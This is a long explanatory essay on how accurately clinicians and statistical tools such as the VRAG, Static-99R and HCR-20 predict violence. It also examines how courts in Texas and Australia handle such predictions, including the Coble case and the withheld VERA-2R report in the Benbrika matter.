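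Mossman's figures don't support the expectation that short-term predictions are more accurate. He found an average AUC of 0.69 for predictions covering three to seven days, 0.72 for one to six months and 0.67 for the long-term studies, and the differences are well within the margin of error. He suggests that long-term violence depends on lasting traits such as age, poverty and a tendency to get drunk, which a clinician can see in an interview as well as at any other time. Short-term predictions may still be right more often in practice if doctors make them mainly about people in crisis, but that would reflect the higher base rate of violence in that group rather than greater skill.

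Clinicians also can't judge their accuracy by how confident they feel. The 1981 monograph describes an experiment in which psychologists predicted students' grades, first from four facts and then from the same four plus 18 more. The extra facts made them less accurate but more confident. Although predicting violence is a different task, a psychiatrist with a thick file could easily make the same mistake.

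### Texas prisoners whom juries found dangerous

None of this research was about people convicted of capital murder. Researchers could study that group directly in Texas, where courts or governors later set aside a few hundred death sentences.

*Gazing into the Crystal Ball* (1989), by James Marquart, Sheldon Ekland-Olson and Jonathan Sorensen, compared about ninety former death row prisoners, all of whom juries had found to be a continuing threat, with just over a hundred capital murderers serving life sentences. The former death row prisoners were no more violent in prison than the others. The study tested jurors' predictions more than psychiatrists', though many of the jurors had heard from a psychiatrist.

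For *Deadly Speculation* (2004), the Texas Defender Service, which represents people facing execution, checked the prison records of 155 defendants whom prosecution experts had predicted would be dangerous. Eight of them (5%) had committed an assault that left the victim needing more than first aid. Another 31 had no disciplinary record, and the rest had broken prison rules in less serious ways. John Edens and colleagues used the same data in a 2005 article. In 2011, Mark Cunningham and colleagues examined the records of 111 former death row prisoners in *Life and Death in the Lone Star State* and also found that few had committed serious assaults.

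The Texas Defender Service said that the experts had been wrong 95% of the time. The group had an interest in a high figure, and it got one partly by defining violence more narrowly than the Texas statute's "criminal acts of violence", which could include a punch that left only a bruise. A few of the prisoners were also executed before they had much time to commit violence. Still, if the experts were right that each of these men would *probably* be violent, more than half should have been, and a looser definition would have to raise the rate of violence about tenfold to reach that level.

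Grigson and Holbrook told Barefoot's jury that prison wouldn't change the risk. Their predictions therefore can't be defended on the grounds that prison prevents violence, especially on death row, where prisoners spend most of the day locked up alone. A defendant whom a Texas jury spares today will in most cases never leave prison, so his conduct there is close to what jurors are supposed to predict. The defense also doesn't explain the 1989 result. Prison restrained the former death row prisoners and the life-sentenced prisoners alike, so if the juries had separated the more violent men from the less violent ones, some difference should have remained.

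### What confinement and official records hide

The same kind of objection applies to the older studies. After the court ruled in their favour, the Baxstrom patients went to other hospitals, where staff could watch and medicate them, and some who assaulted nobody there might have done so outside. When confinement or treatment prevents an assault, a correct prediction looks like a false positive, which inflates the error rate. But hospital staff also record assaults that a neighbour would never report, which can lower the error rate. Among the New York defendants judged dangerous, 42% assaulted someone during their first hospital stay, three times the share later arrested for a violent crime in the community.

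Official records also push the error rate up, because they miss some violence. In the sample of 98 Baxstrom patients released into the community, 14 were violent, but the police arrested only seven of them. The other seven went back to hospital, so a study that counted only arrests would have recorded them as harmless. Official records missed much more in the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, which, as Torrey, Stanley and colleagues describe, followed people discharged from psychiatric hospitals and, like Lidz and colleagues, also interviewed patients and people who knew them. In 1998 its researchers reported that official records showed violence by 4.5% of patients in the first year, while all the sources together showed it for 27.5%.

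An undercount that large could mean that many of the false positives of the 1970s were actually correct predictions. It is harder to defend the psychiatrists who assessed the New York defendants this way. If the true rates of violence were several times the arrest rates, that was presumably so in both groups, and the people judged safe would still be at least as violent as the people judged dangerous. That would change only if records missed much more violence by the "dangerous" group, and there is no obvious reason why they would. If anything, the police are more likely to arrest someone they know to have a dangerous reputation.

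A third difficulty is that researchers can usually follow only people who are released. If judges and doctors release the least alarming of those judged dangerous, the people still confined are the most likely to have proved the prediction right, and a study of the released group will again understate clinicians' accuracy. This problem affects Bridgewater and Patuxent but not Baxstrom or Dixon, where the courts' rulings covered everyone in the same legal position. The low rates of violence in the Baxstrom and Dixon groups are therefore harder to dismiss, even though the patients were older by then and the original judgments about them were years out of date.

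Outside research studies, confinement has the opposite effect and makes predictions look better than they are, because a psychiatrist who confines a harmless man will almost never find out. Steadman begins his paper with four cases in Albany County, New York. In one, a man charged with stabbing two strangers was released after prosecutors couldn't find the witnesses, and within a month the police arrested him for a fatal stabbing. A local newspaper asked how much of the state's violence came from people who "should be in mental hospitals and are not". It could not have run a similar story about patients who should have been released, because nobody knew which ones they were.

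## Do statistical tools predict violence better, and what does a score say about one person?

Statistical tools predict violence somewhat better than clinicians using unaided judgment, and about as well as clinicians using a fixed list of risk factors. But most of the people the tools flag aren't violent afterwards. A court can learn from a score how often earlier people with similar scores were violent. This rate is useful evidence about a defendant if he resembles those people and the evaluator scored him fairly.

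### Formulas against clinicians

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the modern dispute in 1954 with a short book comparing clinical judgment with formulas as ways of combining facts about a person into a prediction. He did not compare ways of collecting those facts. A clinician can supply many of them, including a diagnosis, for a formula to combine.

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that Meehl found about twenty studies comparing clinicians' predictions with a formula's, and the formula did at least as well in every one. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies,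 depending on the analysis, and clinicians did in only 6% to 16%. Neither method had a clear lead in the rest, roughly half.

In a 2006 review of 67 studies, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found formulas 13% more accurate than clinicians overall and 17% more accurate for violent or criminal behaviour, according to Palo Alto University's overview for practitioners, *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*. These gains are modest. If clinicians are right about 60 people in 100, a method that is 10% more accurate is right about 66.

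Most of this research concerned outcomes other than violence. The best evidence on offending comes from *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 31 studies that directly compared tools with unaided judgment, with 45,673 judgments in all. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unaided judgment did. The advantage held across populations and settings, and after the researchers allowed for weaknesses in the studies.

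A formula might predict violence better than a psychiatrist because it gives a fact the same weight every time, and because its designers chose the weights by checking them against what people later did. Psychiatrists seldom get such feedback, especially about the people they help to confine.

Meehl also described the best reason for overruling a formula. A formula might correctly give a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Similarly, a parole board might disregard a man's high score if a stroke has since paralysed him, and few people on either side would object. But clinicians who are free to make exceptions seem to make too many. If they reliably recognised genuine exceptions, they should have beaten the formulas in more of the studies.

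### What goes into a score

An evaluator using the VRAG, the violence instrument described in Section 1, adds up points for twelve factors. Slobogin lists some less obvious ones, including whether the person lived with both parents until 16, how he behaved on any earlier conditional release, and his score on a separate psychopathy checklist. A diagnosis of schizophrenia lowers the total because the tool's designers worked with men from a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario, where many of the patients without schizophrenia had personality disorders and were more likely to be violent again than those with schizophrenia.

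Imrey and Dawid (2015) reproduce the results for those men in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should capture the true long-run rate about 95 times in 100.

| VRAG band | Men | Violent again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 11 | 0 | 0% | 0–26% |
| 2 | 71 | 6 | 8% | 4–17% |
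| 3 | 101 | 12 | 12% | 7–20% |
| 4 | 111 | 19 | 17% | 11–25% |
| 5 | 116 | 41 | 35% | 27–44% |
| 6 | 96 | 42 | 44% | 34–54% |
| 7 | 74 | 41 | 55% | 44–66% |
| 8 | 29 | 22 | 76% | 58–88% |
| 9 (highest) | 9 | 9 | 100% | 70–100% |

The rate rises with every band, so the score separates more violent men from less violent ones. The table implies an AUC of about 0.76. More than sixty later studies on other people have averaged about 0.72, and some decline is normal when a tool is used on people its designers didn't study. But the 100% in the top band comes from only nine men, and the true rate could be as low as 70%. An expert who used the table to tell a jury that a man in that band was certain to be violent would be repeating Grigson's claim.

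The top bands are also small. Bands 8 and 9 together contain 38 men, 31 of whom were violent again, but so were 161 men in lower bands. A court could identify more of the violent men by treating everyone in band 6 or above as dangerous. It would then identify 59% of them, but 45% of the men it flagged would not be violent again.

Static-99R, which evaluators often use in sexual predator cases, works in the same way, using recorded facts about sex offenders such as age, earlier offences and whether any victim was a stranger. A one-point difference in score can mean little. In the results for the tool's predecessor, Static-99, 13% of the 107 men who scored 0, the lowest score reported, reoffended, a higher rate than among men who scored 1.

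Most of the facts behind these scores are fixed, so a prisoner's total hardly changes however he spends the next ten years. The HCR-20, the structured instrument from Section 1, also covers things that can change, such as impulsivity, insight, response to treatment and workable plans for release. In one study Slobogin cites, about 11% of psychiatric patients who scored 14 or less on the HCR-20 were violent within two years, compared with about 75% of those who scored 27 or more.

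### The case for keeping some judgment

Advocates of structured professional judgment accept that unaided clinicians predict violence poorly, but they object that an actuarial score doesn't help anyone prevent it. Suppose a man's assaults all happened in the weeks after he stopped taking his medication. An actuarial tool places him in a risk band. An evaluator using the HCR-20 is supposed to judge how much each factor matters in his case, work out what would lead him to be violent again, and recommend ways to prevent it, such as supervised medication. As Palo Alto University's overview puts it, courts and hospitals want to know under what circumstances someone might be violent and what would reduce the danger, and actuarial tools weren't designed to answer those questions.

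Supporters of actuarial tools object to the last step, in which the evaluator uses judgment, rather than a total score, to rate the person as low, medium or high risk. This seems to bring back the discretion that Meehl's research had discredited. If that discretion does harm, evaluators' final ratings should predict violence less accurately than a simple total of the same factors.

The evidence suggests that statistical tools don't predict violence better than clinicians who use a structured checklist. In a dissertation, Chevalier (2017) compared clinicians' final ratings with checklist totals in 69 samples and found a statistically significant difference in only eight. Among people with the same total, a higher final rating was associated with nearly twice the odds of reoffending. Clinicians apparently do better when a checklist has first made them consider the right facts. A large 2012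 review by Seena Fazel and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between actuarial tools and those that rely on structured judgment.

Much of this research comes from people with a stake in the results. Jay Singh, Martin Grann and Fazel reported in 2013 that studies by a tool's designers found predictive accuracy about twice as high as independent studies did. None of the 25 studies with a designer among the authors disclosed the conflict of interest. Advocates of actuarial tools and advocates of structured clinical judgment both study tools they helped design. Palo Alto University's *When Assessing Sexual Violence, Guided Clinical Decision Making Can Outperform Algorithms* presents a study comparing a structured guide called the Risk for Sexual Violence Protocol with two actuarial tools. One of the study's three authors is Stephen Hart, who helped create the protocol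 and later appeared as Jeffrey Ewert's expert witness. The study may still be right, but a court should want independent researchers to replicate the result.

### How accurate the tools are

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite three reviews of how well the tools rank people. A 2021 review of six bail instruments, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Fazel's 2012 review of 24,827 people found average AUCs of 0.66 for any offence, 0.72 for violence and 0.74 for sexual offences. In 2022, Fazel and colleagues examined nine tools used in sentencing and found AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82. Both extremes came from small samples, where luck has more influence, and the range narrowed to between 0.57 and 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.

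Typical values therefore lie between about 0.64 and 0.75. Mossman's estimate for clinicians in the 1970s was 0.67, though with a wide margin of error, so the tools improve on clinical judgment only modestly.

The predictive values in the 2012 review are more informative for a court. Of the people whom violence tools rated as higher risk, 41% went on to be violent. Of those rated low risk, 91% did not (the negative predictive value). Monahan estimated that at most one in three of clinicians' predictions of violence came true. The base rates differ, so his estimate is only loosely comparable with the 41%, but after three decades of work on better instruments, the tools were still wrong about most of the people they flagged.

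Part of the 91% reflects how few people are violent, so that figure alone doesn't show that the tools are excellent at identifying safe people. The tools do help, since the people they flagged were more than four times as likely to be violent as the people they cleared. These figures support using a score to release low-risk people sooner much more than they support using one to hold someone longer.

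A tool can rank people well and still give the wrong probabilities. *Predictive validity of SVR-20, RSVP, HCR-20, PCL-R* (2025), a field study of people convicted of sexual offences, reported AUCs of 0.67 to 0.85 for violent reoffending, but two of the instruments it tested overestimated how many people would commit another sexual offence. Few validation studies check whether a tool's probabilities are accurate, so a court that receives a percentage usually can't tell whether it is too high.

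Newer methods haven't solved the problem. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies of complex models such as neural networks, covering more than two million people in total. Some AUCs were as high as 0.99, but only eight studies reported calibration, and only three tested a model on an outside group of people. The reviewers judged 31 of the 38 studies to be at high risk of bias.

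The main danger is overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data along with the real ones. Ernest Burgess had the same problem in 1928, when he tested his parole factors on the men he had used to choose them. A complex model needs many more examples to avoid this. The reviewers wanted at least 20 violent people in the data for every factor considered, and half of the 40 models had fewer than ten. In six studies, information used to make the prediction may also have been part of the definition of violence, which would make a model look more accurate than it is. Violence is hard to predict, so an AUC of 0.99 is a reason to look for mistakes of this kind.

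### Can a group's rate apply to one man?

In 2007, Hart and two colleagues, Christine Michie and David Cooke, argued that even a well-tested score is nearly useless for an individual. They started from a sound point about groups. If 50 of 100 men with a certain score reoffend, the true rate among such men might be somewhat higher or lower than 50%. A formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 gives the range. When the observed rate is one half, it simplifies to

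$$50\% \pm \frac{98\%}{\sqrt{n+3.84}}$$

where *n* is the number of men observed. With 100 men, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%.

Hart, Michie and Cooke then set *n* to one to get a range for an individual, which in this example runs from about 5% to 95%. For the fifth VRAG band, they calculated an interval of 27% to 44% for the group and 3% to 91% for a single member. They concluded that the individual margins of error were "so high as to render the test results virtually meaningless". The argument appealed to some lawyers and psychologists because it seemed to prove a long-standing complaint from defendants, including Eric Loomis in Wisconsin, that a score describes other people.

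Imrey and Dawid, both statisticians, show that the calculation is a mistake. In Wilson's formula, *n* is the number of people whose outcomes have been observed. Nobody has observed what the defendant will do, so *n* can't be 1. An observed rate of 50% is also impossible for one person, who either reoffends or doesn't. Even when one person's outcome has been observed, if his true risk is 20%, the supposed 95% interval contains it only 80% of the time.

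A smaller *n* also gives only a less precise estimate of the group's average risk, not an estimate of one member's risk. If researchers had followed 10,000 men instead of 100, the interval would narrow to 49% to 51%, but it would still describe the group's average. Some men's risk could be far from 50%.

Imrey and Dawid use two imaginary groups to explain why ordinary follow-up data can't show how much risk varies within a risk band. In one, every man has a 60% chance of reoffending. In the other, 60% of the men are certain to reoffend and the rest are certain not to. If researchers pick two men at random from either group, there is a 36% chance that both reoffend, a 48% chance that only one does and a 16% chance that neither does. A larger sample wouldn't help, because researchers see each man's outcome only once and the two groups would still produce the same results.

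To tell these groups apart, researchers would have to watch the same men repeatedly, as a doctor can count a patient's migraines each month. But a court can't release a defendant several times to see how often he attacks someone. Without such data or some further assumption, researchers can't calculate a valid statistical interval for his personal risk, even a wide one.

This means nobody can know the defendant's own risk, but the same is true when courts rely on a psychiatrist's opinion or a structured judgment, neither of which comes with a valid range for the individual. If courts required such a range, they would have to give up every kind of prediction. They usually decide without one. Someone who learned that a man had a 50% chance of attempting murder next week would take precautions without knowing whether he would try. Confining people from a high-rate group will prevent more violence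 than confining the same number from a low-rate group, even if nobody can tell which members would have been violent.

Hart, Michie and Cooke also argued that the intervals for neighbouring bands overlap so much that the VRAG's nine bands distinguish only three levels of risk, and Static-99's seven only two. Imrey and Dawid accept that the intervals overlap, but point out that each is calculated without using the steady rise in risk across neighbouring bands. When they fitted a smooth curve through all the results, the intervals narrowed enough to separate five levels for the VRAG and four for Static-99. The curve requires an assumption about how evenly risk rises from band to band. It also lowers the estimate for the top VRAG band from 100% to between 76% and 89%, which is more believable.

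The critics tried other calculations in later papers. Cooke and Michie applied a formula for continuous measurements, such as height, to a yes-or-no outcome. Hart and Cooke used a legitimate method on 90 offenders, only 16 of whom had reoffended, and got wide intervals. Their result was a fair warning against tools built on small samples, but more data would narrow the intervals.

### Which group, and where?

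The refutation leaves one serious difficulty, which is that every defendant belongs to many groups. One instrument might place a man among people with a 35% rate of violence and another among people with a 55% rate, and both rates could be correct. Imrey and Dawid acknowledge that there may be no objective reason to prefer either rate. Slobogin wants the comparison group to resemble the defendant closely in background and criminal charges. That makes the rate more relevant, but the group is smaller, so its rate can be estimated less precisely. When 13% of 100,000 offenders reoffend, the interval around that rate is less than half a percentage point wide, whereas the interval for the 107 men who scored 0 on Static-99 ran from 8% to 21%.

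Researchers built the VRAG in Canada, and Slobogin considers it problematic to use the tool in the United States before testing it on more diverse American populations. A tool can also go out of date as rates of violence change, or work differently in the countryside than in a city.

The error can be large. In the Ontario sample, 31% of the men were violent again. Suppose a court uses the VRAG in a place where only 10% of similar offenders will be violent again, and that it separates violent from harmless men equally well there. Band 8 contained 11.5% of the violent men in Ontario and 1.6% of the others, so being in that band multiplies the odds of violence by about seven. Starting from local odds of 1:9 gives 7:9, or 44%, while the published table gives 76%. For band 5, the local rate would be about 12% instead of 35%.

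The AUC would be the same in both places, so researchers who reported only the AUC could call the tool valid locally even though the tool's percentages were far too high. To correct the percentages, someone has to follow local people and count how many are violent.

Structured judgment avoids giving a wrong percentage, but its "high risk" label has the same weakness, though it is harder to see. *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk* suggests that the rate of violence among people with that label should rise and fall with the local base rate, and that clinicians in different places may also use their discretion to put different kinds of people in the category. A judge who hears "high risk" without a local rate therefore has to guess how likely violence is.

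### Scores that favour the side that pays

Even a well-tested tool needs evaluators who score people the same way whichever side hires them. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested whether experts do this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files and score each offender on the psychopathy checklist and Static-99R. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

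The experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores. The largest gap in any one case was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts. The effect was generally larger on the psychopathy checklist, where the evaluator must judge qualities like remorse, than on Static-99R, which depends mostly on recorded facts.

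Opposing experts also disagree in real trials, but that may be because lawyers choose experts who already lean their way. Murrie and colleagues ruled this out by assigning experts to sides at random, so the difference between the two sides must have come from the experts' belief that they worked for one of them. The experiment left out cross-examination, which might make experts more careful, as well as the long working relationships and repeat business that could make the bias worse.

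An actuarial formula doesn't remove this bias if one of its inputs is a matter of opinion. The VRAG includes the psychopathy checklist score, and most of the VRAG's bands are only about seven points wide, so a few extra points can move a man from band 5 to band 6 and raise his stated risk from 35% to 44%. Published accuracy figures may not reflect the problem, because researchers often use raters who aren't working for either side. In the study of Hart's protocol, for example, research assistants scored the offenders from their files. A tool that performs well in those conditions may do worse when the prosecution or the defence is paying the rater.

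## Do courtroom safeguards filter out weak predictions?

Courtroom safeguards have stopped few weak predictions of dangerousness. American judges have two tests for keeping unsound expert evidence from a jury, but many have applied them leniently to these predictions or not at all. In experiments, mock jurors gave more weight to a clinician's opinion than to a statistical score, even after the other side had attacked the opinion. In Australia, a government department withheld a study that cast doubt on its own risk tool while the government was asking a court to keep a man in prison beyond his sentence.

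### Two tests for expert evidence

Justice White answered the critics in *Barefoot* by saying that cross-examination and opposing experts would expose a bad prediction. A judge can also exclude such a prediction before the jury hears it.

The older test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted to use the results of an early lie detector that measured blood pressure. A federal appeals court rejected the evidence because the method had not yet gained general acceptance in its field. Under *Frye*, a judge mainly has to find out whether the relevant profession accepts the method.

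*Daubert* (1993), a lawsuit over whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, required federal judges to decide for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable. They can ask whether anyone has tested it, whether other researchers have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether any standards govern its use and whether the field accepts it. Most states now use a similar test, but several, including Illinois and Washington, still use *Frye*.

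James Grigson's testimony against Thomas Barefoot should have failed both tests. His own profession had told the Supreme Court that such predictions were unreliable, and he had no written method that anyone could test. In *Flores v. Johnson* (2000), federal appeals judge Emilio Garza applied the *Daubert* factors to similar testimony in another Texas case and concluded that it met none of them. He still voted against the prisoner because *Barefoot* was binding precedent.

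Courts have had several reasons for not screening these predictions strictly. *Daubert* interprets a federal rule of evidence, so it doesn't bind state courts, and evidence rules often don't apply at sentencing, as in Eric Loomis's case in Wisconsin. The federal death penalty statute also lets jurors hear information that the ordinary rules would exclude. In Texas, where the rules do apply, courts use a looser test for "soft" sciences such as psychology. The field must be legitimate, the testimony must fall within it, and the expert must properly use its principles, but the expert doesn't have to know how often his predictions are wrong.

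Some courts have also held that a clinician's opinion isn't scientific evidence in the relevant sense. California judges have exempted psychologists' predictions about sex offenders from the state's version of *Frye* on this ground. Illinois's highest court, by contrast, required actuarial tools to pass *Frye*, and decided in 2004 that they did. The result is perverse, because an expert who relies on experience and has never counted his mistakes may avoid a test that a tool with a published error rate has to pass.

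### An unreliable expert and a valid death sentence

A defendant may gain little even when a court applies the rules. Billie Wayne Coble killed his estranged wife's parents and brother in Texas in 1989. A federal court later set aside his death sentence. At a new sentencing hearing in 2008, the prosecution called Richard Coons, a psychiatrist who had interviewed him in 1990.

Coons testified that Coble would be dangerous. According to Reinert's *Brief for Evidence and Criminal Law Scholars as Amici Curiae*, Coons used a "personal methodology" that no published research supported, and he didn't know the main studies on such predictions. He had lost his notes from interviewing Coble and hadn't assessed him again, although Coble had by then spent eighteen years on death row without violence. In *Coble v. State* (2010), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court,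 held that the trial judge should have excluded the testimony because the prosecution hadn't shown that it was reliable.

The court upheld the death sentence anyway because it considered the mistake harmless. The test for harmlessness depends on the kind of error. If a trial judge violated the Constitution, the prosecution must show beyond a reasonable doubt that the violation didn't contribute to the verdict. If the judge broke only a rule of evidence, a Texas court ignores the error unless it had a substantial effect on the jury. The court read *Barefoot* to mean that the Constitution doesn't forbid unreliable predictions, so it applied the second test, which is much easier for the prosecution.

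It then found that the jury had plenty of other evidence of danger, including the murders and Coble's earlier violence. The defence had called Mark Cunningham, the psychologist who studied former death row prisoners, and the judges thought he had rebutted Coons effectively. The prosecutor had also said little about Coons in his closing argument.

These are sensible reasons to doubt that Coons decided the case. But they also mean that the better a defence lawyer rebuts an unreliable expert, the more easily an appeal court can rule that admitting the testimony was harmless. Coble's jury heard the rebuttal and still found him dangerous. The verdict doesn't show whether the jurors ignored Coons, believed him or would have reached the same finding without him.

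In a brief for eight law professors, Reinert asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hold that the Constitution sets a minimum standard of reliability for experts in death penalty cases. Otherwise, the professors warned, a state with lax evidence rules could call a palm reader to testify. They argued that *Barefoot* at most lets states use some testimony about future danger, not all such testimony regardless of quality. The Court declined to hear the case in 2011, and Texas executed Coble in 2019. The Texas ruling still gave other defence lawyers a precedent for objecting to testimony like Coons's.

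### What mock jurors believe

Psychologists have staged sentencing hearings to compare how jurors respond to different testimony, which a single verdict can't show. The best-known experiment appears in *The Effects of Clinical and Scientific Expert Testimony on Juror Decision Making in Capital Sentencing* (2001), by Daniel Krauss and Bruce Sales. Mock jurors considered a capital case in which an expert predicted that the defendant would be dangerous. The expert relied on clinical opinion for some jurors and on an actuarial tool for others. Krauss and Sales also varied how the defence responded, using cross-examination and an opposing expert.

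The clinical testimony influenced the jurors more, even after the defence had attacked it. This is a problem for White's theory, under which the adversary process should make jurors trust the weaker method less. In a 2003 follow-up by Krauss and Dae Ho Lee, mock jurors discussed the case before deciding and still found clinical testimony more persuasive.

One likely explanation is that an actuarial expert has to admit under cross-examination that the tool is wrong about many of the people it flags and that it describes a group. A clinician who says he has seen many men like the defendant gives a lawyer much less to challenge. In another experiment, in 2004, Krauss and colleagues had some mock jurors solve maths problems first to put them in an analytical frame of mind, while others drew pictures. Those who solved maths problems gave more weight to the actuarial testimony, while those who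 drew pictures gave more weight to the clinician. So the preference isn't fixed, although this exercise would hardly be practical before a death penalty hearing.

Many of the participants in these experiments were students, and none of them was deciding whether a real person would die. The experiments also measured how much the testimony influenced jurors, rather than whether jurors got the answer wrong. Since tools are only modestly more accurate than clinicians, a modest preference for clinicians would do limited damage. The more serious finding is that cross-examination didn't correct the preference.

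### What judges do with risk scores

Judges see many more defendants than jurors do, so they might be expected to spot a bad score. They don't follow scores automatically. About half the American states use risk tools somewhere in sentencing or corrections, and Slobogin (2021), in *Preventive Justice*, writes that all of them let the decision-maker disregard the result. He cites a 2016 study of Virginia in which judges overrode the tool's recommendation in 40% of cases. They imprisoned 42% of the offenders the tool had recommended for an alternative to prison, and gave an alternative to 23% of those it had recommended for prison.

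An override filters out a weak prediction only if the judge can tell which predictions are weak. The Virginia figures don't show whether judges can, because no one knows how the 42% would have behaved if the judges had released them. Research on clinicians who overrule formulas gives some reason to expect that many of the overrides made the predictions worse.

Judges may also have good reasons for an override that are unrelated to accuracy. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the same state and found that the scores led to longer sentences for high-risk offenders and shorter ones for low-risk offenders, but total imprisonment and reoffending hardly changed. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk largely because of their age. A judge may agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he is less to blame than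 a 40-year-old.

Requiring judges to consider a score doesn't seem to change this much. In 2011 Kentucky made judges consider a score when setting bail and told them to presume that lower-risk defendants should go free without paying. Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that releases rose only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Slobogin wants a stronger rule, a presumption in favour of the tool's result. He argues that overrides waste much of the tools' value, which he sees mainly in getting low-risk people out of prison.

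### The study an Australian department kept back

Cross-examination also depends on lawyers knowing what is wrong with the evidence. Under Division 105A of Australia's Criminal Code, a court can keep a convicted terrorist in prison after his sentence ends. The court must be satisfied "to a high degree of probability" that he poses an "unacceptable risk" of committing a serious terrorism offence, and that no less restrictive measure would be enough. Like many American commitment laws, the statute sets a demanding standard of proof but doesn't define the level of risk that must be proved. It also requires the government to disclose facts that count against an order. When Australia's High Court upheld the law in 2021, it listed this duty among the safeguards.

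The government's experts used the VERA-2R, a structured checklist for violent extremists. In 2018 the Department of Home Affairs commissioned Emily Corner and Helen Taylor, of the Australian National University, to test it and a second tool, Radar. They delivered their report in May 2020.

In *Testing the Reliability, Validity and Equity of Terrorism Risk Assessment Instruments*, Corner and Taylor reviewed the research behind the tools and ran experiments in which assessors applied them to written case histories. Agreement between assessors using the same tool fell below an acceptable standard. The VERA-2R's predictions were poor. Radar's predictions were good, perhaps because its users relied on their own knowledge rather than the tool. Corner and Taylor also objected that the VERA-2R covered only 14.2% of more than 1,500 factors that studies had linked to extremism. This criticism is weaker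 than it sounds, because they found only three themes consistent across those studies (social networks, being male and being young), and nobody could use a checklist of 1,500 items.

Corner and Taylor wrote that the research behind the two tools was too weak to reasonably expect either to beat chance. They inferred this from the quality of the research, not from a measured accuracy rate, so The New Daily (2023) overstated the result when it reported that the tools predicted no better than flipping a coin. Corner and Taylor also warned that the tools would probably perform differently outside an experiment.

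*Testing the application of violent extremism risk assessment*, a 2024 study of 50 Australian extremist offenders, also found that the VERA-2R predicted poorly, although the two assessors' ratings agreed well. Both assessors were researchers on the study, so their agreement may be weak evidence that experts hired by opposing sides would agree.

Abdul Nacer Benbrika, who had led a terrorist organisation, was the first person to need the 2020 report. His 15-year sentence ended that November, and on 24 December 2020 a judge in Victoria ordered that he be kept in prison for three more years. According to Naylor (2024), in *That funny feeling in Division 105A of the Criminal Code*, the validity of the risk assessment was a key issue at the hearing, but the department had not disclosed the 2020 report.

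The report came out almost by accident, when Grant Donaldson, then the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, an official who reviews such laws, noticed it on Corner's web page. He used his legal powers to get a copy around September 2022. It became public in his hearing, which INSLM's *Post sentence orders* dates to 21 November 2022. Three weeks later, Benbrika asked for a review of his detention. By then he had spent nearly two years in prison under an order that his lawyers had contested without the best evidence against it.

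Justice Hollingworth, who heard the review, published her reasons on 5 June 2024. She called the department's explanation "utterly disingenuous" and found that someone had asked the researchers to rewrite the report to make it more favourable to the department. INSLM's *Statement* records that the government blamed "error and inadvertence". She didn't accept that explanation, but made no findings of wrongdoing against particular officials. The department had also failed to disclose four other expert reports.

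Exposing the tool's weaknesses didn't free Benbrika from restrictions. The government's expert rated his risk "moderate-low" and his own expert called it minuscule, but Hollingworth found an unacceptable risk that he would radicalise others. In December 2023 she replaced his detention with supervision in the community, which the government was by then seeking. She made the order for one year instead of the three the government wanted, partly so that it wouldn't benefit from hiding the report.

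AAP's *Probe of Dutton overseeing terror case document failure* reported that Alan Robertson, a former federal judge, was appointed to investigate what officials had done. The problem then recurred in *Attorney-General (Commonwealth) v Benbrika (No 2)* (2025), where the government disclosed two documents only just before and during the trial. Both undermined the evidence of its own psychiatrist, according to 11 St James, the chambers of the barrister who represented the police and the security service. A single lawyer had in practice decided whether to disclose one of the documents.

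The department was also the VERA-2R's only licensee in Australia, so it controlled both the tool and the study of it. A defendant therefore had little chance of discovering the problem himself.

### What reformers would change

The simplest reform is to exclude expert predictions of dangerousness. This would have kept Grigson's and Coons's predictions from the jury, but a Texas jury would still have to predict whether the defendant would be dangerous, using the crime and his reputation, as Jerry Jurek's jury did. A rule that applied to both sides would also exclude experts like Cunningham, who can tell jurors how rarely convicted murderers commit serious assaults in prison.

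Donaldson went further and recommended abolishing post-sentence detention for terrorists. He questioned whether valid evidence about the risk of extremist violence could ever exist, because there are too few terrorist offenders for useful statistics. Bassi, Coyne and Campbell, in *Protecting Australians from Convicted Terrorists*, replied that Parliament should keep the detention orders and fix the risk tool. They pointed to Ahamed Samsudeen, who stabbed people in an Auckland supermarket in 2021 while under surveillance by New Zealand police. The case is good evidence that supervision can fail, but a single correct warning can't show how many people would be detained because of false ones. The Australian government had not responded to Donaldson's report by November 2024.

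A second proposal is to admit only tools that researchers have validated on people like the defendant and for the legal question in the case. Courts could do this under *Daubert* without new legislation. But few tools would qualify. Slobogin, who supports using risk tools, concluded that they would rarely meet the requirements he thinks the law should impose. A strict version of this rule might exclude almost as much as a ban, at least until someone paid for better studies.

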